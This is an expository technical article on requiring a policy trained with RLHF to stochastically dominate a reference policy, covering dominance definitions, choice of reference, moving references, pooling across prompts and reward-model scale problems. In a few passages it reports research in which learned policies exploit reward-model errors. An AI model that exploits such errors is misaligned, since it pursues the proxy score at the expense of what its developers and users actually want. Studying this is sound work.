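# Requiring a learned policy to stochastically dominate a reference policy

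## What the requirement says and what it buys

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that it scores higher. The system follows a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the current room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward at each step is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over one episode, such as one night. Because the policy, the environment or both are random, each policy has a distribution of returns, and comparing two policies means comparing their distributions.

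A language model fits the same description. Its situation is a prompt and its action is the entire response. In the usual setup, one prompt and one response make up an episode, so the return is the reward of that response. The reward comes from a second model, called the reward model, rather than from an environment. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train the reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. Training the language model to get high scores from the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference fine-tuning.

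A policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit errors in the reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it stood before this stage of training. The training maximises

average reward − β × KL(learned policy ‖ reference policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the learned policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is the average, over responses drawn from the learned policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for that response. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty limits distance only, and a short move can still be a move for the worse.

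In that formula the reference policy is an anchor, but it can also serve as a baseline that the learned policy must not fall below. Most work on such baselines concerns average performance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safe policy improvement as finding, from a fixed dataset, a policy that improves on the baseline with high probability, up to a stated slack. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a language-model version, in which a system draws N responses from a reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Their cautious rule picks the N with the largest lower confidence bound on the average improvement, and goes back to N = 1, the plain reference model, if no bound is above zero.

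A policy's average score can rise while its bad outcomes get worse. Stochastic dominance rules this out by requiring that, for every threshold, the learned policy is at least as likely as the reference to score above it.

### First-order dominance

Suppose the reference policy returns 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, each with probability one fifth. Two learned policies, A and B, are candidates to replace it. Each also has five equally likely returns, sorted here from lowest to highest.

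| | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Middle | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Fourth | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Highest | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |

The cumulative distribution function F(t) gives the probability that an outcome is at or below t. An outcome X dominates an outcome Y in the first order if F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t, that is, if X is at least as likely as Y to exceed every t. The reference is certain to return more than 1. Candidate A does so with probability 0.8, so it does not dominate the reference, even though it matches or beats the reference at every threshold from 2 upwards. Candidate B dominates the reference because it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold.

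Dominance can also be defined with quantiles. The quantile function Q(p) is the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with probability at least p; for the reference, Q(0.5) is 5. X dominates Y exactly when Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2025), in *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions*, call the equivalence of this form and the one using F obvious; it holds because Q is the curve of F read from the other axis. When both sides have the same number of equally likely outcomes, one can check dominance by sorting both lists and comparing them row by row, as in the table. A is below the reference in the first row, so it does not dominate. B equals the reference in two rows and exceeds it in three, so it does.

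Dominance can also be described in terms of preferences. A utility function assigns each return a number for how much an evaluator values it, and it is non-decreasing if a higher return is never worth less. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) restates a 1969 theorem of Hadar and Russell that X dominates Y if and only if the average utility of X is at least that of Y for every non-decreasing utility function. These functions include every step function that equals 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The average of a step function is the probability of exceeding its threshold, so if X does at least as well as Y on all of them, it meets the threshold definition of dominance. Conversely, any non-decreasing function can be approximated by a constant plus a sum of step functions with positive weights, so if X does at least as well on each step, it does at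 least as well on the sum. The return is itself a non-decreasing utility, so a dominating policy's mean return is always at least as high as that of the policy it dominates.

The remaining form pairs values of X and Y. Evaluating both quantile functions at the same uniform random number U between 0 and 1 gives a pair of values, one with the distribution of X and the other with the distribution of Y. By the version of Strassen's theorem in *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015), X dominates Y exactly when the X value in this pair is at least as high as the Y value with probability 1. For B and the reference, the pairs are the rows of the table. The pairing is a mathematical construction, and it does not imply that a user who received a 5 from the reference would receive a 6 from B.

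The same construction can measure how far a candidate is from dominating the reference. In *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, Müller and Wiesel (2026) measure how much the supposedly better outcome falls short in each pair, and look for the pairing with the lowest average shortfall. This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to match the probability mass of one distribution to that of another while minimizing a quantity such as this average. Dominance holds when the minimum is zero. The minimum is 0 for candidate B and 0.4 for candidate A, because one of A's pairs in five falls short by 2.

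### Second-order dominance and CVaR

Second-order dominance is a weaker requirement. X dominates Y in the second order if every risk-averse evaluator who prefers more to less weakly prefers X. These evaluators have non-decreasing, concave utility functions, so each additional point of return adds no more value than the one before. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance because it already covers these evaluators.

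*Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes second-order dominance as a comparison of conditional value at risk (CVaR) at every risk level. CVaR is the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases, meaning the lowest returns or the highest cost or harm scores. This description follows from Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's definition, in which X dominates Y if the area under X's quantile function from 0 to p is at least as large as the area under Y's for every p. Dividing that area by p gives the average of the worst fraction p.

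A policy that always returned 5 would satisfy this requirement. It would average 5 over the worst fifth of cases, against the reference's 2, and 5 over the worst two fifths, against 3. The gap narrows as more cases are included, until the overall means tie at 5. This policy would fail first-order dominance because it never returns 6 or 8, as the reference sometimes does. Candidate A still fails under second-order dominance because it averages 0 over its worst fifth of cases, and higher returns in other cases cannot make up for that.

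### What dominance buys

The requirement ensures that evaluators with different attitudes to risk agree that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. For example, one evaluator might care about the mean return, a cautious one might value each return at its square root, and one drawn to high returns might value each at its square.

| Average utility | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
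|---|---|---|---|
| Return itself | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Square root | 2.186 | 2.185 | 2.326 |
| Square | 29 | 46 | 35.6 |

All three prefer B to the reference, as would anyone who prefers more of this reward to less. They disagree about A. The cautious evaluator is very slightly against it, and someone more cautious would object strongly. An implementer who has established dominance therefore does not need to know whose attitude to risk should count, which helps when a system serves many people or when nobody has settled that question. Dominance also guarantees that the mean is no lower, that CVaR is no lower at any level, and that the chance of clearing any pass mark is no smaller.

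The evaluators agree only that B is at least as good as the reference, and some may be indifferent between the two. Two of the three would rather have A, so B is not necessarily the best available policy. The agreement also covers only people who want more of the reward as measured, so it no longer holds if the measurement is wrong.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018), a philosophical paper on choice under uncertainty, calls dominance "an extremely modest principle of rational choice". It is hard to dispute that, when two prizes are equally likely, one should want the chance at the better prize. The principle is modest as a rule for choosing between two options because often neither dominates the other, and the rule then gives no answer. It becomes very strict when a learned policy must dominate the reference policy before anyone deploys it, because the learned policy is then rejected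 whenever neither dominates.

### What it costs

Dominance is a partial order, and for many pairs of distributions, neither dominates the other. This is true of A and the reference, and of A and B. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which applies dominance to the harm scores of language models, names this as the practical drawback of dominance. The requirement would exclude a policy that returned 1 with probability one fifth and 100 otherwise, even though its mean would be 80.2 against the reference's 5.

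Müller and Wiesel write that exact dominance is "often too demanding", and their examples support this. A random payoff with any chance of falling below a fixed benchmark cannot dominate it. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), one can dominate the other only if they have the same spread. For example, the reference's returns might be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned policy's normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 2. The learned policy then fails to dominate only because of thresholds below −100, a hundred standard deviations under the reference's mean, where nobody will ever observe a return.

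Müller and Wiesel relax the requirement with a parameter γ between 0 and 1, where γ = 0 requires exact dominance and γ = 1 only compares means. The smallest γ at which a candidate passes is its total shortfall in quantiles divided by its total gain. Candidate A falls short by 2 in one row and gains 7 across the other four, so it passes when γ is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. Anyone who never values a point of return more than 7/2, or 3.5, times as much in one part of the scale as in another will accept A. That factor seems generous if a return of 0 stands for a slightly unhelpful answer. If it stands for an injury, many people would put the factor far higher, and A should stay excluded.

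Tarsney offers a different way to resolve incomparability. People often ultimately care about the sum of an option's own payoff and other uncertain amounts that don't depend on the choice. He shows that with enough of this background uncertainty, an option with a higher average payoff can dominate on the total, though less easily when its advantage rests on tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs. Incomparability therefore depends partly on what one includes in the outcome. This helps only a little in certifying a policy, because the requirement normally applies to the measured return alone.

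Because dominance is a partial order, there may be no policy that dominates all the others, so finding one is not a well-posed training objective. The standard solution, which Dentcheva and Ruszczyński introduced in 2003, uses dominance as a constraint. Among the policies that dominate the reference, it chooses the one with the highest average return or the best value of some other objective. Cen and colleagues object that this procedure cannot separate two policies that meet the constraint and have equal averages, even if one dominates the other. Their objection applies to second-order dominance but not to first-order dominance, because if one policy first-order dominates another and their means are finite and equal, their return distributions are identical.

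### The reference as a fallback

Although the requirement is strict, at least one policy always satisfies it if the reference policy is among the candidates. Each quantile of the reference's returns is at least as high as itself, so the reference meets the requirement, and an implementer who finds no acceptable improvement can keep it. This holds only if the requirement is weak dominance, where each quantile must be at least as high as the reference's, not strictly higher.

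Without this property, the requirement may be impossible to meet. In finance, for example, an investor may want a portfolio that dominates a benchmark distribution of returns, but may not be able to buy the benchmark itself. *Portfolio Optimization Based on Markowitz Stochastic Dominance Criteria* (2025), which works with related forms of dominance, notes that the set of admissible portfolios may then be empty. Similarly, a learned policy might be required to dominate a target distribution that somebody wrote down, or the record of a system that no longer runs.

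An implementer can also mix the fallback with other policies. If they use B in a random tenth of episodes and the reference in the rest, the mixture still dominates the reference, because its probability of exceeding any threshold is a weighted average of B's probability and the reference's, and B's is at least as high. Using A even rarely breaks dominance, because the mixture can then return 0, which the reference never does.

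The requirement leaves several decisions to whoever imposes it. They have to choose the reference carefully, since dominating a poor policy is a weak guarantee. They also decide whether to compare single responses or whole episodes, and whether to pool all prompts and users or require dominance within each. They need a training method that moves a policy towards dominance, although a condition at every threshold is awkward to optimise directly. Certifying dominance is a separate problem, because the true distributions are unknown and have to be estimated from a finite sample. Finally, they have to decide how far to trust the reward, since a policy can dominate on the proxy reward that developers measure and optimise but do worse on what people care about.

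## Choosing the reference policy

An implementer who requires dominance accepts whatever the reference does, so the choice of reference decides how much protection the requirement gives.

For language models, the usual candidate is the supervised fine-tuned model, a pretrained model that developers have trained to imitate example responses before any reinforcement learning. If a policy dominates this model, the later training has not lowered the chance of exceeding any given level of reward. However, the model may be poor at what the later training is meant to teach. Chittepu and colleagues used such a model as the reference for harm scores, and their scoring model judged only 55% of its responses to the test prompts safe. A policy that gave unsafe responses 45% of the time could still dominate it. Their training objective required a set amount of improvement over this reference, and the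 resulting models gave safe responses 88% to 97% of the time.

When a system learns from a fixed dataset, the natural reference is the policy that produced the logs. Dominance over that policy guarantees that replacing it lowers no quantile of the returns, but still permits every kind of accident in the logs, as often as it happened before. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* similarly criticizes safe policy improvement methods for assuming that the baseline is already safe and setting no minimum level of safety for the result. It proposes a separate requirement, called a shield, which removes any action that, on a pessimistic reading of the data, would leave the system unable to reach its goal while avoiding unsafe states with at least a stated probability. The implementer has to specify the unsafe states and know which transitions between states are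 possible.

The currently deployed version is the reference that matters most to existing users. An update that dominates it gives them results at least as good overall, but may keep all of its faults. The deployed version may also differ from the policy that generated the logs, which often span several releases.

Human demonstrators are the obvious reference for a system that takes over their work. Dominance guarantees a distribution of results at least as good as the group's, but it allows the policy to make serious errors as often as the group does. Suppose nine demonstrators in ten make a serious error in 0.1% of cases, and the tenth makes one in 10%. The group's rate is 1.09%, so a policy could make serious errors about eleven times as often as a careful demonstrator and still pass. The requirement is also demanding, because the policy must produce outstanding results at least as often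 as the group does.

### References that reject or permit too much

A policy that refuses every request or does nothing seems a cautious choice of reference. If it always returns 0, requiring dominance over it ensures that the learned policy never returns less than 0 but doesn't otherwise restrict its returns. Suppose a learned policy returns 100 with probability 0.999 and −1 otherwise. Its mean return is 99.899, but it fails the requirement because it sometimes returns less than 0. It also fails under second-order dominance, because its average return in the worst 0.1% of cases is −1, while the reference's is 0.

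Such a floor is sensible if a return of −1 stands for a death, but not if it stands for a wasted minute. In the second case, the implementer can relax the requirement. With Müller and Wiesel's tolerance, the policy passes once γ reaches about 0.00001, far below the 2/7 that candidate A needed. *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2015) describes another relaxation, by Noyan and Rudolf, which compares CVaR over a smaller set of levels. If the implementer checks only the worst 1% and larger fractions, the policy passes easily, because its worst 1% averages 89.9. However, this check can miss a rarer disaster, because better outcomes within the same 1% raise the average.

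The choice of score also affects how hard it is to dominate a reference policy that always refuses. Refusals usually get very low harm scores, so almost no policy that answers questions can dominate this reference on harm. But refusals usually get low helpfulness scores too, so a mediocre policy may dominate it on helpfulness.

A poor reference can make the requirement too weak, because a learned policy can dominate it without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose the reference returns −100 in a disaster, which happens 5% of the time, and 10 otherwise. A learned policy with the same 5% chance of returning −100 and a return of 50 otherwise dominates the reference, and raises the mean return from 4.5 to 42.5.

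An implementer can avoid both failures by specifying a target distribution. A target of −1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise accepts the policy that the constant reference rejected, and a target with a disaster rate of 0.1% rejects the policy that the poor reference accepted. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2012) uses a fixed benchmark of this kind, which need not come from any policy. It requires the long-run distribution of the per-step reward to dominate the benchmark in the second order. This reward can differ from the one being maximised, so a designer could maximise profit while holding a safety score to the benchmark. The constraints are linear in how often the system visits each state-action pair, so linear programming can find the best policy.

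A target guarantees and permits exactly what its author specified, so someone has to justify the numbers. Unlike a reference policy, it also provides no fallback.

### When the reference moves

Developers who release many versions can compare each candidate with either the original or the version now in use. Using the current version as a moving reference is safe if dominance is exact, because when each version's quantile function is at least as high as the previous one's at every p, the newest is also at least as high as the original's. The moving reference is also stricter, because a new version cannot lose earlier gains.

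A tolerance, however, can let the worst outcomes get worse with every update to the reference. *Almost Dominance* (2023) restates a theorem of Leshno and Levy that a closely related form of approximate dominance is equivalent to agreement among a fixed class of evaluators. If all of them weakly prefer version 2 to version 1 and version 3 to version 2, they also weakly prefer version 3 to version 1, even if the lowest return falls each time. Candidate A lowered it from 2 to 0. A successor could lower it to −2, gain 7 points elsewhere as A did, and pass at the same γ. After ten such updates, counting A's, the lowest return would be −18.

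A fixed tolerance gives no lasting protection, because each update can lose that much again. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposed model lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated. In another, the models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the specificity of the model in use at the end; sensitivity was almost the same.

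| Each update compared with | Slow decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| The original model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The model now in use | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Every model approved so far | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each proposed update with the model in use let quality drift downwards through steps that were each acceptable, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Comparing updates with the original model prevented this drift, but when the original was weak, it let later models lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Comparing updates with every approved model, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals, did well in both simulations but slowed the adoption of good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, specificity averaged 0.753 over the run with this method, against 0.778 with comparison to the original.

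These simulations concern two average measures, but an implementer can apply the same rule to dominance. A policy dominates every approved version exactly when each of its quantiles is at least as high as the highest corresponding quantile among those versions. If comparisons are exact, dominating the latest version is enough, but if they are estimated, keeping the older versions as references protects against a mistaken approval.

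Such mistakes become likely over many updates. If twenty candidates that should fail each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With a moving reference, that mistake lowers the standard for the next candidate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier statistical protections against this deterioration work only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues had already seen the problem in a simulation where the models' relative quality changed over time. Their rule of comparing with every approved model ended at a specificity of 0.63, while keeping the original model would have given 0.77.

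Errors in the reward can build up too. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. In each round they collected new preferences and trained a new reward model. Restarting every round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust choice, though it limited how far training could go. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy exploited the reward model in the second round and did not recover, and its average score from the stand-in judge stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

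Their experiment varied the starting point of training and did not impose dominance. A moving dominance reference could make recovery harder still. A policy that exploits the reward gets high scores, so a successor that gives up the exploit may fail to dominate it. Rescoring both policies with the newest reward model helps only if that model no longer rewards the exploit. Even if the original were kept as a permanent second reference, the successor would still have to dominate the exploiting policy, so the developers would have to withdraw that policy as a reference.

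### A reference known only through its data

Sometimes nobody can run the reference again, because the system has been retired or the decisions came from people. If the logs record returns, those returns are a sample from the reference's return distribution, and comparing distributions requires nothing else from the reference. Some training methods require more, such as baseline bootstrapping, which needs the reference's action probabilities because it copies them wherever data are scarce.

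*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the baseline policy's action probabilities by counting. In each state, an action's estimated probability is the share of recorded visits in which the baseline took it. In states that don't appear in the logs, every action gets the same probability.

They then ask what remains of the safety guarantee. Suppose an algorithm, given the true baseline, produces a policy whose average return is at most ζ below the baseline's, with probability at least 1 − δ. With the estimate in its place, the shortfall against the true baseline is at most ζ plus

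2 R H × √[(3m + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N)]

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here R is the largest possible size of a reward, m is the number of pairs of state and action, and N is the number of recorded episodes. H is 1/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor, the share of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The proof splits the comparison in two. The algorithm's own guarantee limits how far the learned policy can fall below the estimated baseline, and the added term limits how far the estimated baseline can fall below the true one.

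No setting of the algorithm reduces the added term. If one did, a developer could pretend that an optimal policy had produced an empty dataset and obtain a guarantee of near-optimal performance. The term depends on the number of episodes, not the number of steps, because steps within an episode are not independent.

The term is large for modest datasets. Two policies can differ in average return by at most 2RH, so the square root is the added shortfall as a fraction of that maximum. With 50 states, 4 actions, 1,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.05, this fraction is 0.55. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 122,000 episodes.

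The guarantee also covers only the average return, and only algorithms that already have a valid guarantee of their own. Simão and colleagues apply it to a softer form of baseline bootstrapping, which allows small departures from the baseline everywhere. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that the safety proof for this form relies on an assumption that fails in some environments. In its counterexample, one state leads to many equally likely end states, and there is less data on each end state than the assumption requires.

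In experiments, the estimate worked much better than the bound suggests. On random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, about 100 episodes were enough to bring the worst 1% of results from ordinary baseline bootstrapping close to those with the true baseline. In a harder test on a simulated helicopter, the estimate came from a neural network trained to predict the logged actions, and each method learned from 1,000 separate datasets. The table shows how often the learned policy's average return was above the true baseline's.

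| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrapping, true baseline | 93% | 99% |
| Ordinary bootstrapping, estimated baseline | 58% | 97% |
| Softer bootstrapping, true baseline | 99% | 100% |
| Softer bootstrapping, estimated baseline | 76% | 99.6% |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning, no baseline | 0.1% | 7.6% |

With the smaller datasets, results were considerably less reliable when the baseline was estimated than when it was known, but using an estimate was far better than using no baseline. The percentages compare average returns across datasets, so an implementer cannot use them to determine whether any one policy's returns stochastically dominate the baseline's.

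### Tests for a reference

The reference should itself be acceptable at the scale planned for the learned policy. A system that causes one disaster in 10,000 uses may seem tolerable at 1,000 uses a month, which means about one disaster every ten months. A policy that dominates it but handles a million uses a month could cause a hundred disasters a month. If the implementer would not deploy the reference at that scale, they need a stricter target or a separate limit on disasters.

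Developers should be able to sample the reference policy. If it is a language model, they can keep generating responses to new prompts as long as they store the model, its instructions and its sampling settings, since changing any of these changes the policy. Logs contain a fixed number of results, so they may omit rare disasters and make the reference look safer than it was. For example, if a disaster occurs once in 10,000 cases, a log of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not including one.

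Finally, the reference needs results from the situations the learned policy will face. Human demonstrators may have passed difficult cases to a colleague, so their record may lack those cases. An estimated baseline that picks actions at random in unfamiliar states sets a weak standard in those states. If the reference is a model that still runs, developers can test it directly in new situations. Chittepu and colleagues did this with HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts they had not used in training. A separate language model judged their trained models' responses less harmful than the reference's in 67% to 77% of comparisons, and more harmful in 11% to 25%. If only a record of the reference exists, the implementer can restrict the learned policy to the situations in that record or set a target for the others.

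## Comparing over all prompts together or within each one

An implementer can pool each policy's outcomes across all prompts, states and users and compare the two distributions, or compare the policies separately within each prompt. These methods can give opposite answers about whether the learned policy dominates the reference.

Let a context be a prompt, a starting state or a group of users. Suppose context x comes up with probability w(x), and let F(t | x) be the probability that a policy's outcome in context x is at or below t. The policy's pooled distribution is the weighted average

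F(t) = Σ w(x) F(t | x)

over all contexts. Pooled dominance requires F_new(t) ≤ F_ref(t) at every t. Conditional dominance requires F_new(t | x) ≤ F_ref(t | x) at every t in every context.

If both policies face the same mix of contexts, conditional dominance implies pooled dominance. Multiplying the conditional inequality by w(x) and summing over contexts gives F_new(t) on the left and F_ref(t) on the right. *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (2023) states this result for both first-order and second-order dominance, under any distribution of contexts. In the second-order case, every risk-averse evaluator weakly prefers the new policy in each context, and therefore on average.

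A policy can dominate the reference over all prompts together without dominating it within each prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each policy always gives the same response to a given prompt. The new policy raises the score from 0 to 3 on prompt 1 and lowers it from 2 to 1 on prompt 2. The reference's sorted scores are 0 and 2, and the new policy's are 1 and 3, so the new policy dominates when the scores are pooled, even though anyone who asks prompt 2 is always worse off. Pooling ignores which prompt each score came from, so a gain on one prompt can hide a loss on another.

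This pooled result also depends on the mix of prompts. If prompt 2 makes up more than half of the traffic, pooled dominance fails, because the new policy scores above 1 only on prompt 1. Conditional dominance is the weakest condition that guarantees pooled dominance under every mix, because a mix can consist of a single prompt. This guarantee matters when the test prompts differ from those that users will send. But conditional dominance is a very strict requirement, because a slightly lower quantile on one prompt among thousands is enough to fail it.

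### When a policy changes the contexts it meets

A response can't change the prompt it answers, but many systems affect which contexts they encounter next. A robot's actions determine where it ends up, and an assistant's unclear answer leads to a confused follow-up question. In the table, the new policy scores one point more than the reference in both contexts but mostly encounters the worse context.

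| | Score in A | Score in B | Share of time in B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 |
| New policy | 2 | 10 | 10% | 2.8 |

The new policy dominates the reference in each context but does far worse overall, with a 10% chance of scoring above 5, compared with 90% for the reference. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

*Can a small additional claim lower the premium?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) restates for insurance pricing a result that identifies the missing condition. Suppose the contexts can be ordered so that outcomes improve from each one to the next. If the mix then shifts towards the better contexts, the pooled distribution improves in the sense of first-order dominance. If conditional dominance also holds, pooled dominance follows, because the reference would do at least as well under the new policy's mix as under its own, and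 the new policy does at least as well as the reference under that mix.

In the example, the mix shifts away from B. Even a small shift in that direction would break dominance, because the new policy scores above 2 only in B, and dominance therefore requires B to come up at least 90% of the time. The new policy's mean would match or exceed the reference's as long as B came up at least 77.5% of the time.

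An implementer can avoid most of this problem by defining contexts by facts that neither policy influences, such as the starting state or a user's first message, and scoring the whole episode that follows. A policy that tends to end up in bad situations then gets a lower return instead of changing the mix of contexts. Over longer periods, even first messages can change, because users who get poor answers stop asking.

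### Rewards without a common zero

Pooling assumes that a score of 5 means the same thing on every prompt. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons don't guarantee this. Most of them use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x is

exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

where r is the reward. Adding a constant c(x) to every reward on prompt x multiplies each term by exp(c(x)), which cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two rewards differing only by such a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences. They also prove that the best policy under the usual KL-penalised objective is the same for both. Ordinary RLHF can therefore ignore the constants, but a pooled dominance test cannot.

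In a variant of the earlier example, the score on prompt 1 still rises from 0 to 3, but the score on prompt 2 falls from b to b − 1. Whatever b is, the model predicts that people prefer the new response 95% of the time on prompt 1 and 27% of the time on prompt 2.

| | Reference, sorted | New policy, sorted | Pooled dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | Holds |
| b = 10 | 0, 10 | 3, 9 | Fails |

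Pooled dominance holds when b is between 1 and 3 and fails otherwise. Preference data that only compares responses to the same prompt cannot determine b, however much there is, so it cannot show whether pooled dominance holds. Conditional dominance fails at every b, because b shifts both policies' scores on prompt 2 by the same amount.

Rafailov and colleagues' training method does select one constant for each prompt. It defines the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the reference's. This fixes the constant so that exp(r/β) averages 1 over the reference's responses. The reward is then unique, but the choice of constant is a convention and gives no information about whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and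 colleagues, 2024) nevertheless pools such log ratios over prompts in one of its training objectives, and Chittepu and colleagues pool harm scores in theirs.

### Evidence on whether scores are comparable

In practice the constants are not random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, 2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and tried to predict each model's average reward from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a linear predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variation on held-out prompts. They speculate that reward models learn a single scale because their training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each. However, a constant that varied smoothly with the topic would be just as predictable, even if it were unrelated to quality.

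Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest reward. Across six reward models, the selected responses had average human ratings for helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each reward the average reward of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, which removes any constant shared by all responses to that prompt, and selected again. The average ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.33, so the differences in reward between prompts had carried information about quality.

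Those differences also included much that was absent from the human ratings. In a second dataset, 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores lay between prompts, but almost none of the variation in human ratings did. Scores that are useful for filtering a dataset may therefore be too unreliable for a dominance test, where shifting the scores on a few prompts by the wrong constant can change the result at some threshold.

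### Putting prompts on one scale

Developers can make the constants meaningful by collecting different data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on absolute ratings, so that each prompt's average score matched its average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the responses selected by the model trained this way were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by a model trained without that target. The model without the target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3%, so accuracy within prompts is a poor guide to whether scores can be pooled.

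*Reviving The Classics* (2025) discusses another option, in which annotators compare responses to different prompts. This requires people to judge all responses on one underlying scale. They could plausibly do so when the prompts are two versions of the same question, but it is harder to imagine them comparing a good limerick with a mediocre answer about tax this way.

Another approach is to replace the reward with a score that the constants don't affect. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scores a response by the share of the reference's responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. If there are no ties, the reference's own scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Pooled dominance then requires the learned policy's score to exceed u with probability at least 1 − u, for every u between 0 and 1.

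Ranks don't measure the size of a difference. A fall from the middle of the reference's range to the bottom counts the same for a limerick as for a dose of medicine. Pooling ranks across prompts can also hide losses on individual prompts. Suppose the new policy's responses are spread evenly over the better half of the reference's range on prompt 1 and over the worse half on prompt 2. If the prompts are equally common, the pooled ranks match the reference's exactly, so the policy passes despite doing worse on prompt 2.

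*Wasserstein Policy Learning for Distributional Outcomes* (Huang, Leung and colleagues, 2026) pools outcomes that are themselves distributions, such as each patient's glucose readings, by averaging their quantile functions. The pooled median is therefore the average of the patients' medians. If we average over prompts in the same way, the constants cancel, because each one adds the same amount to both policies' averaged curves. But the new policy in the example would pass at every b, since its average change is +1. Averaging quantiles also erases differences between prompts, so a policy that scores 0 on half of them and 2 on the other half looks identical to one that always scores 1.

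### Losses within a group

The prompts that get worse answers may come mostly from the same people. Suppose 90% of users write in English and 10% in Swahili, and each answer either works or fails. The reference succeeds 80% of the time in both languages. A new model succeeds 90% of the time in English and never in Swahili, so its overall success rate is 81%. With two possible outcomes, dominance only requires a success rate at least as high as the reference's, so the new model passes the pooled test.

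Learned rewards can make such losses harder to detect, because a prompt's constant may depend on who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The reward model gave systematically higher scores under white and male prompts. A lower constant moves a group's scores down the pooled scale, which can determine whether the test detects a loss, as the example with b shows. Comparing the two policies within a group cancels a constant but doesn't remove all of this bias, because the gap in scores also depended on which version of the prompt the language model had originally answered.

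Requiring dominance within each language would catch the failure in Swahili, although individual speakers in a group that passed could still be worse off. An implementer who can recognise the group at the time of use could also keep the reference for Swahili and use the new model for English. The combined system satisfies conditional dominance over the two groups, with success rates of 90% and 80%. As long as the mix of users stays the same, it also satisfies pooled dominance, with an overall rate of 89%.

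### How many groups to check

Finer groups can reveal more losses, but each group then has less data. Balashankar and colleagues use a standard bound to measure the error in ranks estimated from a sample, and the same bound applies to a group's outcomes. With K independent samples, the estimated cumulative distribution is within

√[log(2/δ) / (2K)]

of the true one at every threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ. The table applies this to 10,000 test responses from one policy, split equally between groups. To make the margins hold for all groups at once with 95% confidence, it divides δ = 0.05 by the number of groups.

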